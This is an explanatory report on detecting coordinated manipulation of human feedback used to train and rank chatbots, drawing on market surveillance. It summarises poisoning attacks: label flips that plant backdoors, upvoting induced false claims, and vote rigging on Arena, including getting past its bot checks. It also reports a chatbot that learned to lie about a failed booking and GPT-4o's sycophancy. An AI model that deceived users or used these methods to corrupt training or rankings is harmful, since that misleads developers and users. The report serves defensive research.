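# Detecting coordinated manipulation of human feedback used to train and rank AI models, with methods from securities market surveillance

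## How human feedback reaches a model, and who could skew it

Companies that build AI chatbots train and rank them partly on human judgments. Someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or reads a single answer and marks it good or bad. Each judgment is called a preference label, and large numbers of these labels shape what a model learns to write and where it ranks on public leaderboards. Coordinated manipulation is the use of several accounts to give feedback according to a shared plan to change what a model learns or where it ranks. The accounts may belong to one person or many, and whoever decides an account's votes is its controller.

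Stock exchanges and financial regulators face a similar problem. Traders sometimes act together, or one trader secretly uses many accounts, to move a price, and surveillance teams search order records for signs of this. Nobody appears to have published a test of a complete surveillance system of this kind on preference labels. The case for borrowing market surveillance methods therefore rests on separate pieces of evidence, some from feedback data and some from elsewhere, and it depends a good deal on how the labels are collected.

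### Three channels

For the most popular language models, a professional workforce does much of the judging. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a developer buys the data. The developer signs a contract with a vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions and receives labels in weekly batches. A small contract lasts perhaps six weeks and costs about half a million dollars. The paid rater sees a prompt and two answers, preferably from a recent version of the model in training, and marks a preference on a scale of, say, five or eight steps. Training usually reduces this to a win or loss. In some projects the rater also writes the prompt, by chatting with the model, and in others the developer supplies it. The vendor pays the raters, so it must know something about who they are, but the developer may see little more than a worker number. In that case,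 different companies hold the training data and the identity records.

Feedback also comes from customers who rate answers inside a product. A ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks the user to choose. The user writes the prompt and decides whether to rate anything, while the company decides which model answers and when to offer a comparison. Each rating is tied to a customer account, and the company that trains the model also runs the login. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says these ratings attract developers because they cost nothing and track what keeps customers satisfied. Some companies use the ratings only to compare versions of a model, and others train on them. OpenAI has used them for both purposes.

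Human feedback also comes from public comparison sites. The best known is Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, Arena selects two models and shows their answers without names, the visitor votes, and the names appear. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking. A voter therefore controls the prompt and the vote, but not which models are compared. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every comparison includes at least one publicly available model, at least a fifth of comparisons include only such models, and public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. Arena reweights the votes so that uneven sampling of models does not bias the scores, but this does not address who votes.

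Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to log email and IP addresses, browser and device details, times of access, votes, and whether a visitor copied an answer. Its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) limits each person to one account and bans automated access, payment for votes, and "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes". However, parts of the site work without an account, and the FAQ invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like, although the terms ban excessive voting. In 2024 the site did limit the number of votes per day from one IP address (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024).

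Arena shares some of the votes behind its public leaderboard with model developers, according to its *How It Works*, and publishes a portion for researchers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that customers of Arena's paid evaluation service get samples of the underlying feedback. The privacy policy lets developers use what they receive to improve their products, so a vote in a public ranking can end up as training data. Developers do not generally disclose how often this happens or how much weight those votes carry.

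### From labels to rankings and training

Arena computes its ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Each AI model has a score s, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. To fit the formula, a computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B. Those are odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a score gap of the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. On the chess-style scale, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, the gap is 191 points. Suppose B also beats C in two votes out of three. The fitted scores then imply odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, even though voters never compared A and C directly.

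Now someone adds 20 votes for B against A. The record becomes 75 to 45, the gap shrinks to 0.51, and A's implied odds against C drop from 6 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. C has gained on A although none of the new votes involve C. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* describes an attack that exploits this property through votes in battles where the target, the model the attacker wants to raise, does not appear. The paper simulates the attack with about 1.7 million past votes. Anyone who looks only at votes on the target would miss such an attack.

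Training applies the same formula to individual answers. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). For each labelled pair, in the notation of Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a gap in scores into a probability. Take a pair in which the reward model already puts one answer 2 points above the other. A label that agrees costs 0.13, and a label that disagrees costs 2.13. More to the point, the disagreeing label pulls on the gap about seven times as hard (0.88 against 0.12). A false label on a clear-cut pair therefore disturbs training more than a false label on a close one, though it is also easier for a second reader to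 spot.

The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Using a reward model matters for manipulation because it applies what it learned from a few thousand labels to prompts that no rater saw.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves the reward model out. It measures how much more likely each answer has become than it was under the starting model, and puts that in the place of the reward:

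−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the current model close to the starting one. Each label trains the chatbot directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

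Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not come in pairs, so neither formula fits them. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) works from single ratings. It compares the same log ratio with a baseline that reflects how far the model has moved overall, then pushes answers with a thumbs-up above that baseline and those with a thumbs-down below it. Williams and colleagues ran KTO in repeated rounds on thumbs from simulated users. In one set-up, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the error tended to rate the answer down, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. The users were language models, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often real users would reward such a lie.

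### How much human labels still matter

AI judges now supply part of the preference data, and in mathematics or precise instruction-following a program can often check the answer. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many new teams skip human labels and start from AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. The human share has probably fallen, but the remaining labels may matter more than their number suggests. Zhao and colleagues point out that the builders of several automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, defended their AI judges by reporting how closely the results matched Arena's votes. A skewed vote record would also mislead people who rely on that comparison. Developers still pay for human judgments. LMArena's January 2026 funding announcement, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI,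 Google and xAI among those that use the company's evaluations to improve their models.

The clearest public example of user ratings changing a deployed model's behavior involved no attacker. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' preference for agreeable answers probably amplified the shift.

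Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday and on the Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

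OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial that should have caught the problem gave favorable results, but it relied in part on the same kind of approval that had gone into training. A search for suspicious accounts would presumably have found nothing either, because ordinary customers were giving their own opinions.

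### Disagreement, error, low effort, fraud and manipulation

Labels can mislead training for different reasons, and a detector that confuses those reasons will accuse honest people. Even honest, careful raters can disagree a great deal. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates, who were interested in language research and had unlimited time, to rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. The students gave separate ratings for thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 100 is complete agreement, the scores ranged from about −12 to 27. The study was small and its questions were deliberately subjective, and factual questions would surely produce more agreement. Still, frequent disagreement with the majority on questions like these is very weak evidence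 of bad faith.

Error is different, because there is a right answer and the rater misses it, for example by preferring code that does not run. Low effort means clicking without much reading. Zhao and colleagues call such votes "apathetic" and note that on an open-ended question, a random click looks the same as a vote based on taste.

Paying raters introduces fraud for pay. The rater wants the wage and does not care which answer wins, so one person may run several accounts, or bill for hours of judging done by a script. The resulting labels are poor, but the rater has no reason to favour any particular model. Coordinated manipulation targets a model, a topic or a kind of answer, and the manipulator may do excellent work on everything else. For example, a manipulator can judge nine comparisons with care and lie on the tenth. Gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer that a vendor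 mixes in unannounced, are a natural check on carelessness but a much weaker check on this selective lying.

These groups are hard to separate in practice. Someone who runs ten accounts for the wages could rent them to someone who wants to shift a particular result. A thousand enthusiasts who sincerely prefer one developer's style will also push its model up the ranking, without coordinating. A group's votes count as manipulation when they follow a common plan, which can't be detected from a single label.

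*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that, in chats from Arena's site, the prompts before a user's praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen prompts, and slightly more toxic. Many came from users who were trying to "jailbreak" the model (talk it out of its safety training) and praised it to encourage harmful answers. These users apparently acted alone and meant only to influence the conversation they were in, but a developer who trained on their praise would still be rewarding those answers.

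### Motives and reported cases

In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes, 10 million monthly visitors, and annualized revenue above $100 million from evaluation services. Zhao and colleagues counted 2.0 million votes in October 2024, though the two totals may not cover the same kinds of vote. The growth makes it harder for a fixed number of false votes to shift an established model's rating. A new model is more exposed because Arena may list it once it has at least 1,000 votes and its rating has stabilized.

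A high rank brings a developer good publicity and helps it raise money, while a rival has an interest in lowering that rank. The votes also help developers choose what to release, because Arena lets them test several unnamed variants before a launch. Williams and colleagues mention that users whose ratings are used for training might rate strategically to make a chatbot behave harmfully.

Gamblers can have a motive to skew a model ranking without any connection to an AI company. According to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, one contract on the betting site Polymarket pays out on which company's model tops Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026. An earlier contract, on whether one particular company would have the top model at the end of 2025, drew $1 million in trading from 1,727 traders, according to Struct's *Will Zai have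 the top AI model on December 31*. Trading volume overstates what any one manipulator could have won. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but its reasoning is sound. A bettor knows the deadline and the gap between the leading models, and the false votes only have to stay in the count until the payout.

Confirmed cases are scarce. On October 13, 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 queries to the live Arena site and got past its bot checks. They cast only "tie" votes to avoid contaminating the data. Arena has since worked with other researchers on login requirements, rate limits and the detection of malicious users, so the test is poor evidence about the site's current defenses.

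A Reddit user claimed to have gone much further, rigging Arena votes and profiting from bets on the ranking. Commenters put the winnings at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that a Python script would not be enough to beat its protections and promised a test to show that such an attack fails. The post came down, reportedly at Arena's request. In the reply as commenters quoted it, Arena did not say that it had caught these particular votes. There is no public proof of either the claim or the denial.

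The closest documented parallel comes from music. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart while traders on the betting site Kalshi held contracts on that outcome, which they had earlier priced at about 2.5 percent. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Castle notes that Kalshi had already paid out based on the original chart. Nobody has proved that a bettor bought the streams. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of coordinated manipulation of training labels. Developers and vendors hold the records that would reveal one and have little reason to publish them, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence either way.

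## What poisoning research has measured

There is no confirmed case to study, so estimates of how large an attack must be to succeed come from experiments. Researchers corrupt some of the labels in a dataset, train a model on it and measure how often the model does what an attacker would want. The size matters for surveillance because a scheme that needed a fifth of all labels would be hard to hide, while a single busy account could supply the labels for one that needed only two hundred.

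### Flipped labels and hidden triggers

Much of the early work dealt with backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt, and then does something its training should have prevented. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) planted such a backdoor through preference data. *RLHFPoison* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, a method for choosing which labels to flip, where flipping a label means swapping the winner and loser of a comparison. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) added new poisoned comparisons to a dataset, and *PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of how susceptible different language models are to poisoned data.

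Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the smallest attack from this period in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. The attacker can only flip existing labels, up to a fixed budget, to promote or demote one target answer. For the language-model test, they trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on a public dataset of about 30,000 answer pairs, which annotators had compared for harmlessness. They flipped labels on pairs that resembled the target.

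Flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, or about 90 if the whole dataset went into training, was enough for the attack to succeed completely. The reward model scored what had been the worst answer in the data above the others. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack. The researchers then trained a chatbot against poisoned reward models. The chatbot chose the target answer less than 1 percent of the time without an attack, 93 percent of the time with 1 percent of labels flipped, and 99 percent of the time with 5 percent flipped.

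The conditions favored the attacker, who saw the entire dataset before choosing which labels to flip. The dataset also draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, with many duplicates, so a few flips can change the rating of a whole cluster of near-identical answers. Attacks were harder where the data were more varied. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, the best attack succeeded only a little over half the time with 10 percent of labels flipped. The language-model result rests on a single run because it required so much computing. The figure of 0.3 percent is best read as a lower limit, for a well-informed attacker working on repetitive data.

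Even so, a few paid raters could poison 0.3 percent of a dataset. Wu and colleagues note that the full dataset behind their test contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6 percent of it. The average annotator handled about 4,700 pairs, several times the 990 that make up 0.3 percent. One person could therefore have supplied enough poisoned labels, but only if they had received the right pairs.

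### A user with only prompts and ratings

A customer who rates answers inside a product has less power than this. The customer writes the prompt and rates the answer, but the model writes the answer, so the customer can't type a falsehood into the training data and then approve it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks typically assumed control of both the prompt and the answer, and tests what a customer could do without control of the answer.

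The attacker uses prompts that lead the model to make a false statement sometimes and a true one otherwise, then gives the false ones a thumbs-up. Both outcomes must be possible because the attacker has nothing to reward if the model never makes the false statement, and the reward changes little if it always does. When the developer later trains on the ratings, the false statement becomes more likely, and some of the effect carries over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

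In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, the method for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One test involved an invented animal called a wag. The model had to choose between a statement describing the wag as an African jungle animal and a statement that no such animal exists. The original model picked the false statement 5 percent of the time. The poisoned model picked it 51 percent of the time, or 65 percent if the attack prompts had also included the plain question "What is a wag?" Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60 percent, so that test would not have exposed the attack.

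The multiple-choice scores slightly overstate the attack's effect, because a model choosing at random between the two options would score 50 percent. The weaker version of the attack thus removed the model's knowledge that the animal is fictional but gave it little preference for the falsehood. For comparison, the researchers also inserted false answers directly into the training data, which a customer could not do. That version reached 97 percent in multiple choice and 93 percent when the model had to answer in its own words.

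Invented financial news worked better, perhaps because a small model is already unsure about such questions. The share of false choices rose from 34 percent to about 81 percent with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000. The researchers then varied the amounts of poisoned and honest feedback separately. With only 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time. The attack's success followed the number of poisoned examples much more closely than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while feedback on unrelated subjects does not counteract them.

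The attack did much worse when the model had no options to choose from. For the wag and the false news, the researchers tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10, 30 or 40 percent poisoned, and the model kept giving its old answers. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it produced the false claim in 16 percent of its answers, but an attacker who supplies half of all feedback is easy to notice. The exception was insecure code, where 200 poisoned examples in 2,000 led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60 percent of the programs it wrote. The researchers' explanation is that feedback can strengthen something the model already tends to do more easily than it can replace what the model knows. If they are right, existing bad habits such as careless code, and perhaps flattery, are easier targets than facts.

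Results with DPO were also weak. The paper reports 11 percent in multiple choice and 5 percent in open-ended answers. It calls the effect comparable to that under KTO, but 11 percent is far below 51 or 65. The experiments show little more than that DPO does not offer complete protection.

The researchers also assembled the ratings themselves instead of collecting them from a live product, and they trained only models with about 7 billion parameters. They tested the first step, prompting a model to produce the false statement, on the much larger GPT-5. It did so in 43 percent of attempts, so getting attack material from a stronger model seems feasible. It is unknown whether a few hundred ratings would then shift such a model. A commercial developer would also filter the feedback before training, and the prompts in these experiments look odd enough that a simple text filter would presumably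 catch the crudest of them.

### Number of labels or share of labels

Surveillance is harder if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned labels rather than their share of the dataset. In that case, a developer can't dilute the attack by collecting more honest feedback, and a detector must find the same two hundred labels in a growing dataset. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues that supports the view that the number matters. But a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker who adds comparisons must add them in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

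*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement. It studies DPO on a simplified model that represents each answer as a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. Flipping the label on a given comparison shifts the training gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore calculate the size and direction of the shift from flipping each label in the dataset, and look for a small set of flips whose shifts add up to the push required.

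The required push is the one that cancels the pull of the honest data away from the model the attacker wants. If g stands for that pull and ‖g‖ for its strength, the number of flips must be at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

where β is the DPO setting that governs how closely the model stays to its starting point, and no answer's feature list has a length above 1. With ‖g‖ = 2 and β = 0.1, for example, the attacker needs at least 10 flips.

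The pull is a sum over all the honest comparisons. When many of them concern the attacker's subject, ten times as much data produces roughly ten times as much pull, so the attacker needs about ten times as many flips. When none of them do, extra data adds nothing to the pull. UltraFeedback presumably has nothing about wags and little about a made-up interest-rate decision, so the 10,000 honest examples in *LLM Hypnosis* exerted little pull against the attack. If this is right, an attacker must control a certain share of the data when the subject is popular, but only a certain number of labels, whatever the size of the dataset, when it is obscure. None of these papers tests this directly, but it fits their results, and it suggests that developers should worry most about subjects on which few honest people give feedback.

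Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no attack of a given size can work. Let B be the largest shift from a single flip, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same line. An attacker with K flips cannot come within a distance ε of the required push if

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

With 100 flips and B = 0.2, the shifts can together produce a push of at most 2 if they are all at right angles to one another, or at most 20 if they line up. Flips on near-identical answers all push the same way, which is probably why repetitive data were so vulnerable in the experiment with 0.3 percent of labels flipped.

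The experiments in the paper are small. In one, the algorithms had to find 7 flips among 50 comparisons, and in another, 10 among 401. Each problem had a working attack built in, and the experiments tested whether the algorithms could recover it. They did so under the predicted conditions, but the results don't show how large an attack on a real chatbot would need to be.

### Attacks at two stages of training

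Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages to plant a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when a particular everyday phrase appeared. They then counted how often the model complied. Their main results for DPO come from a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

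When only the refusal examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked right after fine-tuning, but clean preference training suppressed it. The final success rate was zero even with 4 percent of those examples poisoned. Flipping 1.5 percent of the preference labels, with no other poisoning, gave 92.8 percent success, and flipping 2 percent gave 100 percent. With both stages poisoned, 0.5 percent of the refusal examples and 1 percent of the preference pairs were enough for 100 percent success.

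The paper presents this as a better way to divide a fixed budget of 1.5 percent. The comparison is loose, because the two percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5 percent of the 4,500 refusal examples is only 22 or 23. An attacker would also care about effort, and writing a harmful answer takes more effort than reversing a preference. The interaction is clear enough, though, and it was stronger under PPO, the method that trains against a separate reward model. Under PPO, flipping 5 percent of preference labels or poisoning the example answers did almost nothing alone, but the combination worked on the larger models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, though not on the smallest one.

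Wu and colleagues achieved 93 percent success by flipping 1 percent of labels, whereas the backdoor attack had almost no effect under PPO with 5 percent flipped. Wu's attacker wanted one particular answer to win and flipped the labels that most affected that outcome. The backdoor had to override refusals for harmful requests in general, and its flips fell on randomly chosen pairs. The percentage of flipped labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's target and what the attacker knew about the data.

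A developer who tested preference labels on their own could conclude that a PPO pipeline tolerates 5 percent bad labels, and would then set alert thresholds too high. The results are also a reason to keep one record per worker across tasks, since a vendor may employ the same person to write example answers and later to compare answers.

### Votes per place on a leaderboard

Attacks on a public ranking are easier to measure because researchers can rerun its published formula with extra votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones from Chatbot Arena. The simulated attacker recognizes the target model from its anonymous answer 95 percent of the time, an accuracy the researchers had reached for most models they tested. The attacker votes only when the target seems to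 be present.

The paper therefore counts interactions, meaning all prompts sent to the site, separately from votes. These are some of the simulated moves:

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

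The columns differ because models are paired at random. With 129 models and two places in each comparison, each model appears in about one of every 65 comparisons, and most rows show roughly that ratio. (The paper lists 1,236 votes but only 24,000 interactions for GPT-4o mini's rise from fourth to third, which is probably an error.) The paper's text gives the number of votes needed to move one place as under 1,000, but its own figures include moves that took 1,236 and 3,125.

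An operator that records only votes would see a few hundred to a few thousand of them, which are easy to miss. An operator that also records prompts without votes would see tens or hundreds of thousands of visits. Moving a model from fifth to first would take 100 accounts about six weeks if each sent 50 prompts a day.

The effort needed to raise a model's score also depends on how many votes the model already has. Suppose a model has won half of its 1,000 votes and its opponents' scores stay fixed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, about 30 extra wins raise it by 10 points on the chess-style scale. A model with 20,000 votes needs about 590. The leading models in the simulation had between 14,500 and 77,500 votes each, so a newcomer with little more than the 1,000 votes Arena requires for a listing would take far fewer votes to move. The site also shows new models more often, so an attacker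 would waste fewer prompts.

An attacker can also avoid the waste by voting in every comparison, because votes between other models affect the target's score. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* simulates this approach. According to its summary, hundreds of rigged votes can improve a ranking. In its main simulation, 20,000 votes raised the targets about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 places when the attacker voted only on the target. The paper counts every comparison as a vote, so its 20,000 votes correspond to 20,000 interactions in the table above. Voting in every comparison therefore took about 2,000 interactions per place, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that a single place mostly took in the other simulation.

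The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The targets in the vote-rigging simulation started at around 92nd place on average, where a small gain in score presumably moves a model past more rivals than it would near the top. The attacker also knew every model's name and the complete voting history. When the researchers hid the names in half of the comparisons, the gain fell from about 10 places to between 4 and 6. In a more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a program that guessed the names, the paper's two methods raised the target by about five and three places. However, 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place, and the target still gained five or six places when it never appeared in the new comparisons.

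### Defenses that inspect the data

Most defenses against poisoning examine the examples themselves and try to remove the bad ones or reduce their influence. Wu and colleagues tested three on their language-model attack. One searched for comparisons whose numerical representations stood out from the rest. Another trained a first reward model, discarded the comparisons it fitted worst, and trained again. The last, called ALIBI, added random noise to the labels and then corrected for it statistically, so that no single label could have much influence. With 0.3 percent of labels flipped, none noticeably reduced the attack's success.

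ALIBI did better on product recommendations. With 10 percent of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of attempts to promote an item from 100 percent to about 60 percent, and the success rate of attempts to demote one to about 40 percent. Attackers trying to promote an item would still have little reason to stop, since they would succeed more than half the time.

Detectors of this kind cannot distinguish a flipped label on a matter of taste from an honest minority opinion. If the manipulators are consistent, a reward model may also learn their pattern and fit their labels well. Discarding badly fitted labels would then remove honest mistakes and leave the attack in place.

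A detector can have a good summary score and still catch few poisoned labels. A common score is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned example a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over lenient and strict thresholds, but a developer who wants few false alarms needs a strict one. In a made-up example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 catches 6 percent of poisoned labels when its threshold flags 1 percent of clean ones. In a dataset of 100,000 labels of which 300 are poisoned, it would flag 18 poisoned labels and 997 clean ones, a precision of about 2 percent. The 282 poisoned labels left in the data can be enough for an attack to work, according to the experiments above.

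A simpler filter for rankings discards any vote that the existing scores make unlikely. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* also tests this defense, using a simulated site that dropped every vote for a model with less than a 30 percent chance of winning. Attacks that used all comparisons still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten without the filter. Because such a filter also discards honest upsets, it would exaggerate the gaps between models and make it harder for an improved model to climb, even when nobody is cheating.

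### Training that tolerates bad labels

A developer can also stop trying to identify the poisoned labels and limit the damage that any small set of labels can do. A recent version for DPO is Trim-K Robust-DPO, from Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It builds on the same property that the researchers used to design their attack: in the simplified model, the effect of flipping a label is known in advance. The defense gives each comparison i an impact score

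s_i = β ‖ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)‖

where ψ(x, y) is the list of features for answer y to prompt x. The score measures how different the two answers are in the eyes of the model. Swapping the winner and the loser leaves it unchanged, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot tamper with it.

The developer picks K, an upper limit on how many labels an attacker could have flipped. The method ranks all N comparisons by impact score, removes the K highest and trains on the rest. Many of the removed comparisons will be honest, because the method selects those where a flip would have done the most harm.

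The paper proves a limit on how far the training gradient can then differ from the gradient on the full, clean dataset. If δ is the highest score that remains after trimming, and S is the sum of the K scores removed, the difference is at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first fraction is an upper limit on the harm the defense does when the data is clean, which arises because removing honest comparisons changes what the model learns. This fraction never exceeds 4βK/N. The second fraction covers flips that the trimming missed. The paper shows that if training stays within a bounded region, a limit on the gradient also limits how far the finished model can drift.

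Suppose that there are 10,000 comparisons and K = 100, that each removed comparison has a score of 0.15, and that the highest remaining score is 0.05. Without any defense, 100 flips on the highest-scoring comparisons could shift the gradient by 100 × 0.15 / 10,000, or 0.0015. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by at most 0.0005, which is two thirds less. But trimming can itself shift the gradient by up to 0.002 on clean data, so the guarantee only limits the total shift to 0.0025, more than the attacker could cause in an undefended model.

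The formula can never give a result below the undefended worst case, S/N, because S/N is already one part of its first fraction. Trimming helps only if the harm it actually does on clean data is well below the limit, for instance because the removed comparisons carry roughly the same information as those that remain. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank defenses or predict which will do best against a particular attack. In their experiments on three public preference datasets, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons. They also offer a softer version that gives such comparisons less weight instead of deleting them. This version keeps more of the honest information but lets more of an attack through.

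A developer also has to guess K, and risks voiding the guarantee by guessing too low or discarding good data by guessing too high. The proofs hold for the simplified model with fixed features, and the experiments on models beyond that class are small and preliminary. Even a developer who used Trim-K successfully would not know whether an attack had taken place or who was behind it, so the same accounts could try again later with more labels.

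### What the records leave out

In most of this research, a training example has very few parts. Wu and colleagues define one as two answers and a label. Hillel and colleagues use a prompt, an answer and a rating, and both papers on label flips under DPO use a prompt, two answers and a record of which one won. These examples don't include which account gave the label, when it was given, or which other accounts voted the same way. An algorithm that receives only this data has to judge each label by its content, where an honest minority opinion and a paid lie are hardest to tell apart.

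The leaderboard papers are a partial exception, since both also test ways to spot suspicious voters. The papers on training data mention accounts mainly to motivate the research or to give advice. Wu and colleagues, for example, recommend spreading the work over many annotators. Their figure of four dishonest annotators comes from a calculation, and they did not try to find such annotators in the experiment.

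The 200 poisoned ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* show how much the missing fields could matter. Without account names, the developer sees only 200 approvals scattered through 2,000 examples. If the developer knew that one account had given all 200, the attack would be hard to overlook, because an ordinary customer does not approve of the same false claim 200 times. An attacker who expected this check would submit each rating from a different account, so that no single account looked strange. The developer would then need to notice that 200 accounts, perhaps all new and active in the same week, had praised the same unusual statement, and work out whether one person controlled them.

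## How rater quality control works and where collusion defeats it

Companies that employ raters already keep the records that poisoning research leaves out, and use them to find raters whose work is poor. But most of their methods assume that bad raters are careless or unskilled and make mistakes independently of each other. Manipulators working as a group can be careful and skilled, and they deliberately give the same wrong ratings.

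### Screening

Before the work starts, a vendor may require a verified identity, a qualification test or a good record on earlier jobs. A qualification test can miss workers who label the first few tasks accurately and then answer at random, a behavior that Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) mention in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*.

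Work records are weak evidence too, because clients approve nearly everything. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. The study matched ChatGPT histories donated by the workers with records of 712,930 submissions. Clients approved 99.6 percent of the submissions in which ChatGPT had helped with an answer, and 99.7 percent of the others. They paid for all 60 of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

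Workers with equally good records can therefore differ greatly. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, and admitted only people in the United States with approval rates above 98 percent. Its checks flagged 8 percent of the 50 Prolific participants for using a language model, and 83.7 percent of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. Twenty of those 49 also had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. One group may have run several of the accounts, though unrelated people can also share a range of addresses.

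### Gold questions

Gold questions, which have known answers, continue the test while raters work. The vendor warns or dismisses anyone who scores too low on them. Someone who clicks at random on two-way comparisons gets about 50 percent right, and 50 gold questions are usually enough to distinguish that person from a rater who gets 80 percent right.

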